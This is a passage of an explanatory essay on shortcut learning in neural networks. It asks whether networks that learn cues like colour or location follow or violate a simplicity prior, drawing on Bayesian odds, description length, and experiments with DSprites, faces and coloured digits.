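# Whether shortcut learning is a failure of the simplicity prior or its correct application

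## What it would mean for a simplicity prior to fail

Shortcut learning is common in neural networks. A network learns a different rule from the one its builders intended, and this rule works on the training examples and on new examples of the same kind but fails when conditions change. A network trained to recognise cows, for example, may respond to the grass they stand on and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many such cases under this term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In one case, a pneumonia detector had learned to tell which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and did well because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.

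Shortcuts tend to be simpler than the rules they displace, and there is separate evidence that neural networks favour simple rules. Preferring simple explanations is also a respected principle of reasoning, known as Occam's razor. Statisticians formalise it as a simplicity prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing any data, that simpler rules are more probable. A shortcut may therefore be a failure of this preference, or it may be the preference working properly on data that fitted two rules, when only the designers knew which one they meant. Deciding between these views requires saying what would count as failure.

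### Stars and moons

In a very small example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network with three fully connected layers to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures laid out in the same way. But it had learned to sort by location, so its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between object and position.

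Their taxonomy of decision rules classifies this outcome. The widest set contains every rule that assigns a category to a picture, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever there is a white pixel (every picture has some). A smaller set labels the training pictures correctly. Some rules in that set overfit, relying on accidents of the training pictures and failing on new ones from the same source. The rest also label new pictures from the same source correctly, which is all that standard benchmarks test. Shortcuts and the intended rule are both in this last group, and only data that differ systematically from the training set can separate them.

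At least three rules fit the training pictures of stars and moons: sorting by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a network cannot possibly infer from the training data which rule is intended and which is the shortcut, and that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". People sort these pictures by shape out of a habit they had before seeing them.

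This is underdetermination, which means that several rules fit the data. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't resolve it, because a million more pictures with the stars in the same two corners would still fit both the location rule and the shape rule.

### Odds and bits

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the situation exact. For two rules A and B, and with D for the training labels given the images,

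P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

The left side is the posterior odds, or how much more probable A is than B given the data. The first factor on the right is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each rule makes the observed labels. If both rules predict every label equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. In this case, which we call a tie, the prior alone determines which rule is more probable.

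Suppose a prior halves the probability of a rule for every extra bit in its description, and the shape rule takes ten more bits to describe than the location rule. The odds in favour of the location rule are then 2^10, or about a thousand to one, both before the first picture and after the last.

Even so, the shape rule keeps some probability. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) describes Bayesian learning as eliminating the hypotheses that conflict with an observation and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. When both rules fit every observation, neither is eliminated. How confident a sound learner should be about a star in an unfamiliar corner therefore depends on the odds between the rules. At a thousand to one in favor of location, it may confidently answer "moon". If the rules differed by a single bit, the odds would be two to one, and near-certainty would be a mistake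 even though the location rule would still be more probable.

Ties are the easy case. Often the simpler rule also fits the training data less well, and then the two factors pull in opposite directions. The principle of minimum description length puts them in a common currency. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, explain it as a message from Alice to Bob, who already has the inputs and needs the labels. Alice first sends a rule and then whatever Bob still needs to recover the labels with its help. The total length in bits is

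L(rule) + Σ −log2 P(label | input)

where L(rule) is the length of the rule's description, P is the probability that the rule gives to the correct label, and the sum runs over the training examples. A label that the rule gives probability 1 costs nothing to send. At probability 1/2 it costs one bit, and at 1/8 three. The best rule is the one with the smallest total.

This calculation is Bayes' rule in different units. Any probability distribution defines a code in which an item of probability Q takes about −log2 Q bits, so a rule of length L corresponds to a prior probability of 2^(−L). The difference between two rules' totals is the logarithm of their posterior odds. A longer rule therefore has the higher posterior only if it shortens the encoding of the labels by more than its own extra length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) applies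 this account to shortcuts and predicts a move from simple shortcuts to more complex features as the training set grows.

### Short in which language?

All of this assumes that a rule has a definite length. That length is usually defined as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. No algorithm can compute it in general, so experiments use substitutes such as the object's compressed size. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic information theory*, give the standard reply that a program written in one general-purpose language will run in another with a compiler in front of it, so the two languages can disagree about an object's complexity by at most a constant, which is the same for every object.

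The constant hardly matters for very long objects, but it may be larger than everything else in a comparison between two rules whose lengths differ by a few dozen bits. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) shows how to make any chosen string simple by changing one thing about an ordinary machine, so that a certain very short program makes it run the long program for that string. The altered machine can still compute everything the original could.

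The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a related point in the 1950s. Call an object "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the two rules disagree about emeralds first examined after the date. The grue rule looks contrived because its definition mentions a date. But imagine people whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" is defined like "grue" with the colours swapped. To explain "green", they have to say "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen". In their language, the green rule needs a date and takes longer to state.

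Muhlstein proves a general version. For any finite set of hypotheses that fit a finite body of data, and any ordering of those hypotheses, some description language ranks them by length in that order. No language is simpler than the rest, because each comes out simplest when it is used as the standard. He concludes that no notion of simplicity is privileged, and that Occam's razor cannot by itself justify an inference from data.

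The theorem is sound, but it allows a language built around the desired answer, and nobody designs a network that way. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, accept that simplicity depends on language but draw a milder conclusion. Some families of logical rules are hard to learn in one notation and manageable in another, so they don't consider it a defect that simplicity also varies with notation. They defend the preference for simplicity as a practical way to organise a search when little else is known, and agree that it gives no reason to think the simpler hypothesis true. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which a learner biased towards simplicity does no better than random guessing when averaged over all possible target rules. The preference helps only where the world, or the part of it that people choose to study, has the right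 kind of structure.

Whether location is simpler than shape depends on the learner, or on the language used to describe the features. Geirhos and colleagues mention in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every point of an image, could not by design have taken the location shortcut in the stars and moons example. One architecture can easily express location while another can't, even though the images are the same.

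### What random weights show

The main evidence that networks have a simplicity prior comes from networks that nobody has trained. A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fix the function it computes, and a great many settings of the weights yield the same function. If one draws weights at random and counts how often each function f turns up, the frequencies P(f) form a prior in the literal sense. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied to this situation a bound from algorithmic information theory:

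P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

Here K(f) is a computable approximation to the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound rules out functions that are both complex and common. It holds when the map from weights to functions is simple to describe and many weight settings give the same function.

However, as Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, the upper bound does not force a map to be biased. A network that produced every function equally often would also satisfy it. The bias is an experimental finding. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled up to ten billion weight settings of a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. Such a network has 128 possible inputs and hence 2^128 possible functions. The functions that appeared often all had low complexity by a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression,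 the family of methods used in zip files. Extrapolating from their sample, they estimated that the probabilities of different functions span about 39 orders of magnitude.

A correlation of this kind does not show that the simplicity bias makes networks predict well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by weakening the bias. In a ten-layer network with tanh activation functions, a wider spread in the random initial weights leads to a chaotic regime where complex functions are more common. They compared a spread of 1 with a spread of 8. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until it made no errors on them, then tested its predictions on the other 64.

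About 2^64 functions fit the 64 training labels, and a learner that picks among them uniformly does no better than chance. The network with a strong bias toward simplicity made far fewer errors than the one with a weaker bias when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. Weakening the bias in the same way also raised error rates on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

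The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In the strongly biased network, the probability of a given function, P(f), falls roughly as 2^(−K), so the two effects cancel and the total probability is spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity. In the chaotic network, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function, but this bias was too weak to offset the much larger number of complex functions.

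In Mingard and colleagues' formulation of Bayes' rule for this experiment, every function that fits the training set has likelihood 1 and every other function has likelihood 0, so all differences among the fitting functions come from the prior, as in a tie. Their results also bear directly on shortcuts. The strongly biased network was the better learner of the two, and its bias suited its data, but when half the cases were missing, the function it reached most often was typically simpler than the target.

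### From random weights to trained networks

The experiments do not show that training finds the simplest rule that fits. A single simple function may be far more probable than a single complex one, but there are so many complex functions that together they may be just as likely. Keinath-Esmail and Louis stress that the bias in networks is soft in this way, which is different from choosing the simplest function. For some classes of rule, finding the simplest one that fits is also NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time.

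Networks are normally trained by stochastic gradient descent, not by drawing weights at random until a setting fits. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error on a few examples at a time. To connect random sampling to this method, Valle Pérez and colleagues made what they called an informal assumption that gradient descent samples the error-free settings of the weights almost uniformly. Mingard and colleagues tested this assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* and report that it holds to a first approximation across many datasets and architectures.

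Later work finds a larger difference when data are scarce. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied networks whose weights can take only two values, which let them estimate how well a typical setting of the weights with no training errors predicts new cases. With 30 MNIST training digits, the typical setting of their basic network scored 28.5% on the test set, while gradient descent scored 58.7%. With 600 digits, the scores were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap narrowed in most of their comparisons as the data grew, but it remained in all of them at 600 examples. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove that drawing random weights until they fit the training data generalises worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper.

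Gradient descent therefore has its own biases, which may or may not favour simplicity and seem to matter most when examples are few. When a trained network takes a shortcut, the prior over random weights and the training procedure are both possible causes. The measured tendency of trained networks to learn simple rules, usually called simplicity bias, results from both.

### Three complaints

Someone who says that a simplicity prior has failed could mean any of three things.

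The complaint may be about the inference, meaning that a sound simplicity prior would have favoured another rule given the same data. This would apply to a network that keeps using a cue that is right nine times in ten long after the data have made a fully reliable cue the better choice. It also applies to Mingard and colleagues' chaotic network, which erred in the opposite direction by usually settling on functions more complex than the target.

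Alternatively, the inference may have been sound, but the designers meant something else. The problem is then the mismatch between what they wanted and what they put into the training set. Better reasoning would not fix this, because a perfect reasoner with the same prior and the same pictures would have made the same choice. The designers could fix it by adding a few training pictures with stars in the other corners.

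A critic may also argue that the learner applied its measure of simplicity correctly, but that the measure ranks rules badly for the task. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2023) take a position of this kind in *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*. They argue that evolution and decades of engineering have not fully solved problems such as object recognition, so a trivial solution to such a problem is probably a shortcut, and a learner should trust it less because it is simple. This is an empirical claim and could be false for a particular task. They concede that one cannot know in advance whether a shortcut will help or mislead.

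The complaint about the measure and the complaint about intentions can be hard to separate. Designers who know that position is irrelevant can convey this through the data, by moving the objects around, or through the architecture, by using a convolutional network. If they do neither, one can say that the learner had the wrong measure or that the designers left something out, and the choice is partly a matter of taste. By contrast, one can establish an error of inference from the data and a stated prior, without asking what anyone intended.

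What counts as failure also depends on what Occam's razor is for. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi objects to a common argument in machine learning that uses certain theorems to prove the razor. The theorems are valid, and they show that a rule with a short description that fits the training data well will very probably go on predicting well. Shalizi replies that Occam's razor is about truth, not predictive accuracy. A model known to be wrong can predict better than the right one if there isn't enough data to fit the right one.

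He adds that the proofs don't depend on simplicity. They hold because there are few short descriptions, so a good fit is unlikely to be luck, and any small set of rules fixed in advance would work as well. His example is a set of rules with enormous serial numbers, one for each prime number up to the size of the sample. Most of these rules are very long programs, but the guarantee still holds for them.

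These theorems assume that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. On such cases, the location rule for stars and moons performs as the theorems guarantee, so a shortcut is not a counterexample to them. But the rule is false as an account of what makes a picture a picture of a star. The razor has therefore failed if it was supposed to lead to the truth, but not if it was only supposed to give accuracy on similar pictures.

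### What to check in each case

Which complaint applies to an experiment depends first on whether the shortcut and the intended rule fitted the training data equally well. If they did, choosing either rule is consistent with Bayes' rule under some prior, so we cannot conclude from the data that the learner made an error. This is the case in experiments where colour and shape both predict the label perfectly.

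If the more complex rule fit the data better, the next question is whether there was enough data to justify choosing it. Under the description-length formula, a cue that is right 90% of the time leaves about 0.47 bits per label to encode, or about 470 bits over a thousand examples. A rule that is always right is therefore preferable if its description is less than 470 bits longer than the cue's. If it is 2,000 bits longer, a sound learner with a thousand examples keeps the unreliable cue, and its mistakes are due to the small sample.

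The last check, and the easiest to skip, is which measure of complexity makes the chosen rule simpler. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several measures correlate with one another but differ in the regularities they detect, and they leave open which best captures the regularity of real-world data. The measure also has to be chosen independently of the result. If "simple" means "what networks tend to learn", every shortcut is simple by definition and the prior can never fail.

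Even in the stars and moons example, the network learned the slightly longer of two rules that solve the training set, if length is measured in an ordinary programming language. The shorter rule counts white pixels by adding up the whole picture and comparing the sum with a threshold, which is about as short as a rule can be. The network instead learned the location rule, which has to add up two pairs of corners separately and compare them.

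## Colour against shape when both predict the label perfectly

The stars and moons were a small demonstration, and it did not measure how complex each rule was. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tied several cues exactly, observed which one networks used, and estimated the complexity of each. They describe this as the first dedicated study of how networks choose between cues, though they acknowledge earlier experiments of similar design, including one by Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*

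### A training set that leaves the choice open

The design borrows from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a clinical test of how flexibly people can change the rule they use to sort cards. Suppose every image shows an object with one of three colours, three shapes and three sizes. The researchers number the values of each cue from 1 to 3 and train the network only on images whose numbers all agree, using the shared number as the label. These images lie on the diagonal of a grid of all the combinations, so the training set is called "diagonal". Colour, shape or size alone is enough to label every image in it correctly.

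The off-diagonal images, whose size, shape and colour numbers are not all the same, show which cue the network has learned. If small is size 1, triangle is shape 2 and blue is colour 3, a network will label a small blue triangle 1, 2 or 3 depending on whether it sorts by size, shape or colour.

To score a network, Scimeca and colleagues label all the combinations by one cue and count how often the network's output matches the label, then repeat this for each of the other cues. No network can score 100% on two cues. With three labels, a network that sorts only by colour scores 100% on the colour labels and 33.3% on the shape labels, because a third of the images of each colour have the matching shape.

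Their main dataset was DSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a black background, to which they added colour. The competing cues were colour, shape, scale and orientation, while the object's position varied at random. Four cues with three values each give 81 combinations, and the training set contained three of them.

### Colour first, and ethnicity first

The researchers trained three kinds of network: a fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20), and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how to relate them. They trained each from ten random initialisations. All three relied on colour far more than any other cue, with accuracy near 100%. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3% on the other cues, the score expected of a network that uses only colour. ResNet20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that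 order. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks relied most on scale.

The researchers repeated the experiment with two labels on UTKFace, a set of about 33,000 photographs of faces annotated with age, gender and ethnicity. All three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then on gender and then on age. The preference was milder than for colour, and none of the three cues fully accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on the diagonal images, so the researchers suspect that the networks also used an unannotated cue. They interpret the preference for ethnicity as a preference for skin colour, which fits the DSprites result, but they did not test skin colour separately.

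If a company trained such a network to estimate age, using photographs in which age and ethnicity coincided, the network would probably sort people by ethnicity. That could do harm, and Scimeca and colleagues conclude that people must intervene in training to prevent it. But the harm alone does not show that the network made a poor inference from the photographs, since nothing in them indicated that the labels stood for age.

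### How common are the colour solutions?

If networks choose colour because of a prior over their weights, weight settings that sort by colour should be more common than those that sort by shape. Scimeca and colleagues looked for signs of this in ResNet20. Training on the diagonal set rarely produces a network that sorts by orientation, so they trained one network for each cue on the full range of combinations, labelled by that cue. They then examined the neighbourhood of each solution in three ways.

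They first moved the weights in random directions and measured how fast the error on the diagonal images rose. The error surface was wide and flat around the colour solution and formed a narrow valley around the orientation solution. Face images showed the same pattern more weakly for ethnicity and age. However, when they measured curvature separately, the surface was steepest around the gender solution, even though the networks preferred gender to age, so flatness does not always match preference.

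The second test measured basins of attraction, the regions of starting weights from which training leads a network to rely on a given cue. The researchers shifted a trained network's weights by a random amount and trained it again for 50 passes through the data. Networks that had sorted by colour returned to colour even after a large shift, whereas those that had sorted by shape, scale or orientation moved towards colour as the shift grew. Colour had the largest basin, followed by shape, scale and orientation, although ResNet20 preferred scale to shape.

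Finally, they joined pairs of solutions by curves through weight space along which the network made almost no errors on the diagonal images. The network must switch cues somewhere on each curve. On the curve from colour to orientation, it kept sorting by colour until near the orientation end.

These results suggest that colour solutions are abundant, but none of the tests counts them. A curve covers only a tiny part of the weight space, which has one dimension per weight. The basin test also uses gradient descent, so a large basin could reflect the training procedure as well as the number of colour solutions.

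### Complexity as network size

Scimeca and colleagues propose that networks prefer colour because it is the cue with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. They define a cue's complexity as that of the simplest model that reproduces its labels almost without error. To get a computable substitute for this measure, they trained ResNet20s of different widths on each cue separately and recorded how many parameters (adjustable weights) a network needed to get its training error below 1%.

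| Cue | Parameters needed | Rank in ResNet20's preference | Rank by size of basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1.2K | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4.6K | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17.6K | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | over 273K | 4 | 4 |

The figure for orientation is a lower limit, because no network they tried could fit the orientation labels.

They then put these numbers into the random-weights bound of Valle Pérez and colleagues. Colour is the least complex cue, so it has the highest ceiling on how often random weight settings produce it. This is weaker evidence of an actual preference, because the bound is only a ceiling and nobody knows how many bits a parameter is worth. If each counted as one bit and the bound's constant a were 1, the ceiling for colour would be 2^3400 times the ceiling for scale. If actual frequencies differed that much, almost no network would use scale. Yet ResNet20, the architecture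 on which they measured complexity, was the one that made some use of the other cues. The estimates are therefore much better evidence for the order of preference than for its strength.

### Why the choice needs a prior

The cue rules fit the diagonal set equally well, so more diagonal images would not change the odds between them. Any learner that classifies a blue triangle must therefore use something besides the labels. If its prior favours short rules and colour gives the shortest rule, Bayes' rule requires it to choose colour. Scimeca and colleagues come close to this view. They call it an apparent paradox that the bias credited with making networks generalise well also produces shortcuts, and resolve it by noting that the test conditions differ.

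Whether the networks were too confident is harder to judge. Suppose training picks each rule with its posterior probability. If the odds in favour of colour were only ten to one, all ten runs of an architecture would still choose colour about 39% of the time. Ten unanimous runs are therefore consistent with either a moderate preference or an overwhelming one.

Other learners break the same tie differently. From a very young age, people tend to extend a new word to objects of the same shape. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) gave a miniature diagonal set to three models that accept both images and text (versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini). They might call a green cube a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", then ask about a yellow cube. Overall, the models chose by shape more often than by colour, and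 in these naming tasks the tendency was stronger with images than with written descriptions.

These models learned from a few examples in a prompt after extensive earlier training, so the comparison with a small network trained from scratch is indirect. The authors call their investigation preliminary, but it shows that the examples don't force a learner to choose colour. In the written versions, mentioning colour first shifted the answers towards colour. The authors suggest that the models may treat word order as a hint about what the speaker considers important. If so, the wording supplied some of the information about intentions that a diagonal set lacks.

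The "too-good-to-be-true" prior of Dagaev and colleagues would also count against colour. They implement it by training a small network, then giving less weight to the images it has learned to classify when they train a larger one. In a diagonal set, the small network could learn to classify every image by colour, leaving no images to emphasise when training the larger one. The prior would still favour shape, but this implementation needs some training images whose labels colour does not predict.

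### Does breaking the tie require an intervention?

One labelled image from off the diagonal, where the cues disagree, can help a learner choose between the rules in a way that no number of diagonal images can. If the designers add a small blue triangle and label it 2, the colour rule and the scale rule both mislabel it. A learner might still keep colour and store the triangle as an exception, because "sort by colour, except for this image" can be shorter than a rule about shape. The longer the shape rule is compared with the colour rule, the more such images the learner needs before it switches to shape.

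In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) study language models that answer questions about causes by relying on correlations, which they regard as a causal variant of shortcut learning. They make the stronger claim that correcting this requires interventional evidence, which comes from deliberately setting the value of a variable and observing the result. They argue that more data, better architectures and standard regularisation (a penalty on needlessly elaborate solutions) cannot correct it. With the images, one might intervene by repainting a triangle and checking whether its label changes.

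The theorem they cite covers a narrower situation. Two observed quantities, X and Y, are correlated because a hidden third quantity affects both, and X has no effect on Y. If a learner's reward depends only on X and Y, the reward gives it no evidence against a direct effect, which would explain the correlation just as well. More observations of the same two quantities will not break the tie. But the theorem assumes that the learner's models can represent the direct effect, and it covers only what can be learned from the reward. A learner would avoid the mistake if its architecture could not represent the direct effect, or if it had a strong enough prior against that effect. The theorem therefore supports the claim about data but not the one about architectures.

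In their simulation of this situation, one learner also makes an error of inference. Over 500 rounds, the learner that observed only outcomes raised its probability for the direct effect to 0.99, while its probability that the hidden quantity affected X stayed at 0.30. A second learner, which could set X itself, lowered its probability for the direct effect to about 0.01. Since the correlation fitted both explanations, a learner that considered both and followed Bayes' rule would have left the odds between them unchanged. The first learner became nearly certain without evidence that distinguished them. A learner can make this error even in a perfect tie, where there would be nothing wrong with choosing the simpler rule.

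Images of coloured shapes differ from this case because the learner's input includes both colour and shape. A labelled photograph of an ordinary blue triangle separates the colour rule from the shape rule just as well as a repainted one does. Even unlabelled images can help, as Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) show in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They studied two methods that train several classifiers to fit the same labelled images while making different predictions on a second, unlabelled set. In one experiment, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, and in the labelled set the digit 0 always came with a car and the digit 1 with a truck.

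One method worked best when the unlabelled pictures always reversed this pairing, and the other when they mixed digits and vehicles evenly. With other mixtures, either method's accuracy could fall by up to 30 percentage points. When the unlabelled pictures kept the original pairing, neither method could separate the two rules, as expected if more data of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

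A learner that finds both rules must still choose between them. Benoit and colleagues assume in their experiments that something picks the better classifier, and note that in practice this takes a few labelled examples or a person's judgement. They also find that architecture matters a great deal. With the labelled images fixed, they could choose unlabelled images that let a fully connected network succeed while a ResNet18 did no better than chance, or the reverse. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing a network's activation functions can also steer it towards either of two equally predictive cues. Chang and Geng are right that more data of the same kind will not help, but an intervention is only one of several ways to break a tie. Designers can also supply ordinary examples in which the cues predict different labels, or change the learner's prior through its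 architecture.

### Is the explanation circular?

Choosing colour is a correct application of a simplicity prior only if colour really is simple. Scimeca and colleagues measured its simplicity with ResNet20s, then used the result to explain which cues ResNet20s rely on. A critic could object that this shows only that networks rely on the cues that similar networks learn easily. The parameter counts also depend on training, since a very small network might be able to represent orientation even if gradient descent never finds the right weights.

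The objection is serious, but it does not make the explanation empty. The researchers measured each cue alone, and the resulting order could have differed from the order of preference. The measurements also fit the findings that scale becomes the preferred cue when colour is absent, and that colour is preferred in two architectures not used in the measurements.

In an earlier experiment, Hermann and Lampinen made images with seven classes in which colour and shape, or shape and texture, always agreed. Before training two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, they tested how well a linear classifier could read each cue from the networks' internal activity. Colour was easiest to read, then shape, then texture. After training, the networks represented colour more clearly than shape when those two agreed, and shape more clearly than texture when those two agreed. In some layers of AlexNet,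 shape was harder to read after training than before. The measurements on untrained networks therefore correctly ranked the cues, but they measured availability, which is how easily a particular network can extract a cue. Availability need not match the length of a rule in any other language.

An independent check is to compare how long a program would need to be to compute each cue from the pixels. A program for colour adds up the red, green and blue values over the whole image and reports which total is largest. A program for scale counts the pixels that aren't black and compares the count with two thresholds, plus a correction because a square and a triangle of the same nominal scale cover different areas. A program for shape needs a quantity that stays the same when the object moves, grows or turns, such as the ratio of its area to the square of its perimeter. Orientation is harder still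 because a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, so the program must identify the shape before it can interpret the angle.

This rough comparison gives the same order as the parameter counts. Colour and orientation seem likely to stay at the two ends in any ordinary programming language. Scale and shape are closer, and a language with a built-in command for measuring outlines might reverse them. The gaps are also much smaller than the parameter counts suggest, since the orientation program would hardly be 200 times as long as the colour program. But under a prior that halves with every extra bit, even a difference of 100 bits gives odds of about 10^30 to one, so a learner that ranked programs by length would also choose colour with near certainty.

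The same check cannot be done for the faces, because nobody can write a short program that recognises ethnicity, gender or age from pixels. Scimeca and colleagues report complexity estimates only for the DSprites cues. The idea that networks relied on ethnicity rather than age because ethnicity is simpler depends on an analogy between skin colour and the colour of a shape.

Even for DSprites, a match between the order of simplicity and the order of preference does not show that simplicity caused the choice. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, trained ResNet-18 networks on images that each contained two features, such as a blue circle and a plus sign, either of which identified the class. They then combined features from different classes to see which the networks followed. The more pixels a feature occupied, the more the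 networks preferred it. Swapping the sizes of the largest and smallest features reversed the preferences, and when they matched pixel counts, they found no preference for colour, shape or texture as such. Varying the hue of the blue circle or making it resemble the green circle also weakened the preference for it.

Pixel count does not depend on any network, so this result avoids the circularity. Pixel count also differs from description length, because a program that looks for a large blue circle need be no longer than one that looks for a small one. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) offers a related explanation of why a network prefers one linear feature to another when neither is simpler in the usual sense. It attributes the preference to the standard training objective, which favours solutions that separate the classes by a wide margin.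 A feature with large numerical values can provide a wide margin with small weights. Geirhos and colleagues likewise argue that the architecture, training data, objective and optimisation method together determine which solution is easy.

In DSprites, every pixel of an object shows its colour, while two shapes of similar size differ mainly near their outlines. Colour therefore has both the shortest program and the strongest signal, so Scimeca and colleagues' experiment cannot show which of these made the networks rely on colour.

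## Colour first, digit shape later as the training set grows

In Scimeca and colleagues' images, every cue predicted the label perfectly, so adding more images of the same kind could not change the relative odds of the rules. But when the simpler cue is less reliable, an ideal learner should stop relying on it after enough examples. Marty and colleagues calculated how many examples this takes and compared that number with the behaviour of trained networks.

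### Two lines that cross

They start from the description-length formula and average it over all the training sets of a given size that one might draw. If a rule p needs h(p) bits per label on average, its expected total for N examples is

L(p) + N × h(p)

Some of the cost per label is unavoidable, because labels may be partly random even to someone who knows exactly how they arise. This part is the same for every rule, so it drops out of any comparison. What remains is the excess, the extra bits per label that p costs because its probabilities differ from the true ones (statisticians call this the Kullback-Leibler divergence). The ideal learner therefore chooses the rule with the smallest value of

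L(p) + N × (excess bits per label)

Plotted against N, each rule is a straight line that starts at the rule's length and rises by its cost per label. The line for colour starts low and climbs steeply, and the line for shape starts higher and climbs slowly. Setting the two totals equal gives the size at which they cross:

N* = (L_shape − L_colour) / (h_colour − h_shape)

With fewer than N* examples, colour gives the shorter total, and with more than N*, shape does.

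Suppose, using made-up numbers, that colour indicates the right label 90% of the time and shape 98%. Encoding each label then takes 0.469 bits with colour and 0.141 with shape, a difference of 0.328 bits. If the shape rule itself takes 2,000 more bits to describe, its total description becomes shorter than colour's after 2,000 / 0.328, or about 6,100, examples. This calculation uses average code lengths, so the best point to switch in a particular training set would typically differ by about 300 examples if the two cues err independently.

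The next table keeps the shape rule as it is and varies the reliability of colour.

| Colour is right | Bits per label with colour | Bits saved by shape | N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.811 | 0.670 | about 3,000 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.328 | about 6,100 |
| 97% | 0.194 | 0.053 | about 38,000 |
| 97.9% | 0.147 | 0.006 | about 360,000 |
| 98% | 0.141 | 0 | infinite |

As colour's reliability approaches shape's, the saving shrinks to zero and N* grows without limit. In the last row, where the two are equally reliable, the lines are parallel and colour takes 2,000 fewer bits than shape however many examples the learner sees.

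At the other extreme, a very small training set doesn't justify sending any rule. With two equally common labels, Alice can list each example's label in one bit. A colour rule that is 50 bits long and right 90% of the time becomes worth sending only after about 94 examples.

### Digits, colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the formula on EMNIST, a collection of 280,000 handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as below 5 or at least 5. The researchers assigned each digit to one of two "environments" and coloured it red or green. In the first environment, low digits were green and high digits were red, and in the second the colours were reversed. If three quarters of the images come from the first environment, colour predicts the label 75% of the time.

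Some versions also had a watermark, a column of 32 on-or-off pixels along the right edge. Each environment had its own bank of random patterns. The watermark carries no information about the digit, but it reveals the environment and therefore how to interpret the colour. The metal token on the X-rays similarly identified the hospital. A network that has learned all the patterns can predict the label from colour and watermark together, but it will fail on images with new watermarks.

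The researchers studied two main scenarios. Scenario A had no watermarks. Colour predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, and digit shape always did. In Scenario B, the two environments were equally common, which made colour useless by itself. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels at random, so digit shape was correct only 85% of the time. They chose the colours afterwards, so colour and watermark together always predicted the label correctly. To use them, however, a network had to learn 100 patterns.

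### Rule length as learning time

Applying the formula requires knowing the length of a rule that exists only as a network's weights. Listing the weights gives a length that is far too large. Blier and Ollivier (2018) calculate in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that a million weights at ordinary precision take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as it takes to send all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels without a model.

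Prequential coding, which never transmits the weights, gave much shorter descriptions. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks and agree on a training procedure. Alice encodes the first few labels using the untrained network's predictions. Both then train their networks on those labels, which leaves them with the same weights, and Alice uses the improved predictions to encode the next labels in fewer bits. When Bob has received every label, he can train the final network himself. The 60,000 training labels of MNIST take about 4,100 bits this way, compared with 199,000 bits without a model.

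This total covers both the labels and the rule. To isolate the rule, Marty and colleagues subtract what the labels would have cost if the fully trained network had encoded all of them:

L(p_N) ≈ Σ [−log2 p_i(label i) + log2 p_N(label i)]

Here p_i is the network trained on the examples before the i-th, and p_N is the final network. On a graph of the network's loss (in bits per label) against the number of examples, the rule's length is the area between the curve and its final level. If a network guesses between two equally likely labels for 50 examples and then gets every label right, it has learned a 50-bit rule, whereas 2,000 examples of guessing would make the rule 2,000 bits long. The researchers note that a rule is simple in this sense if the network learns it from few examples.

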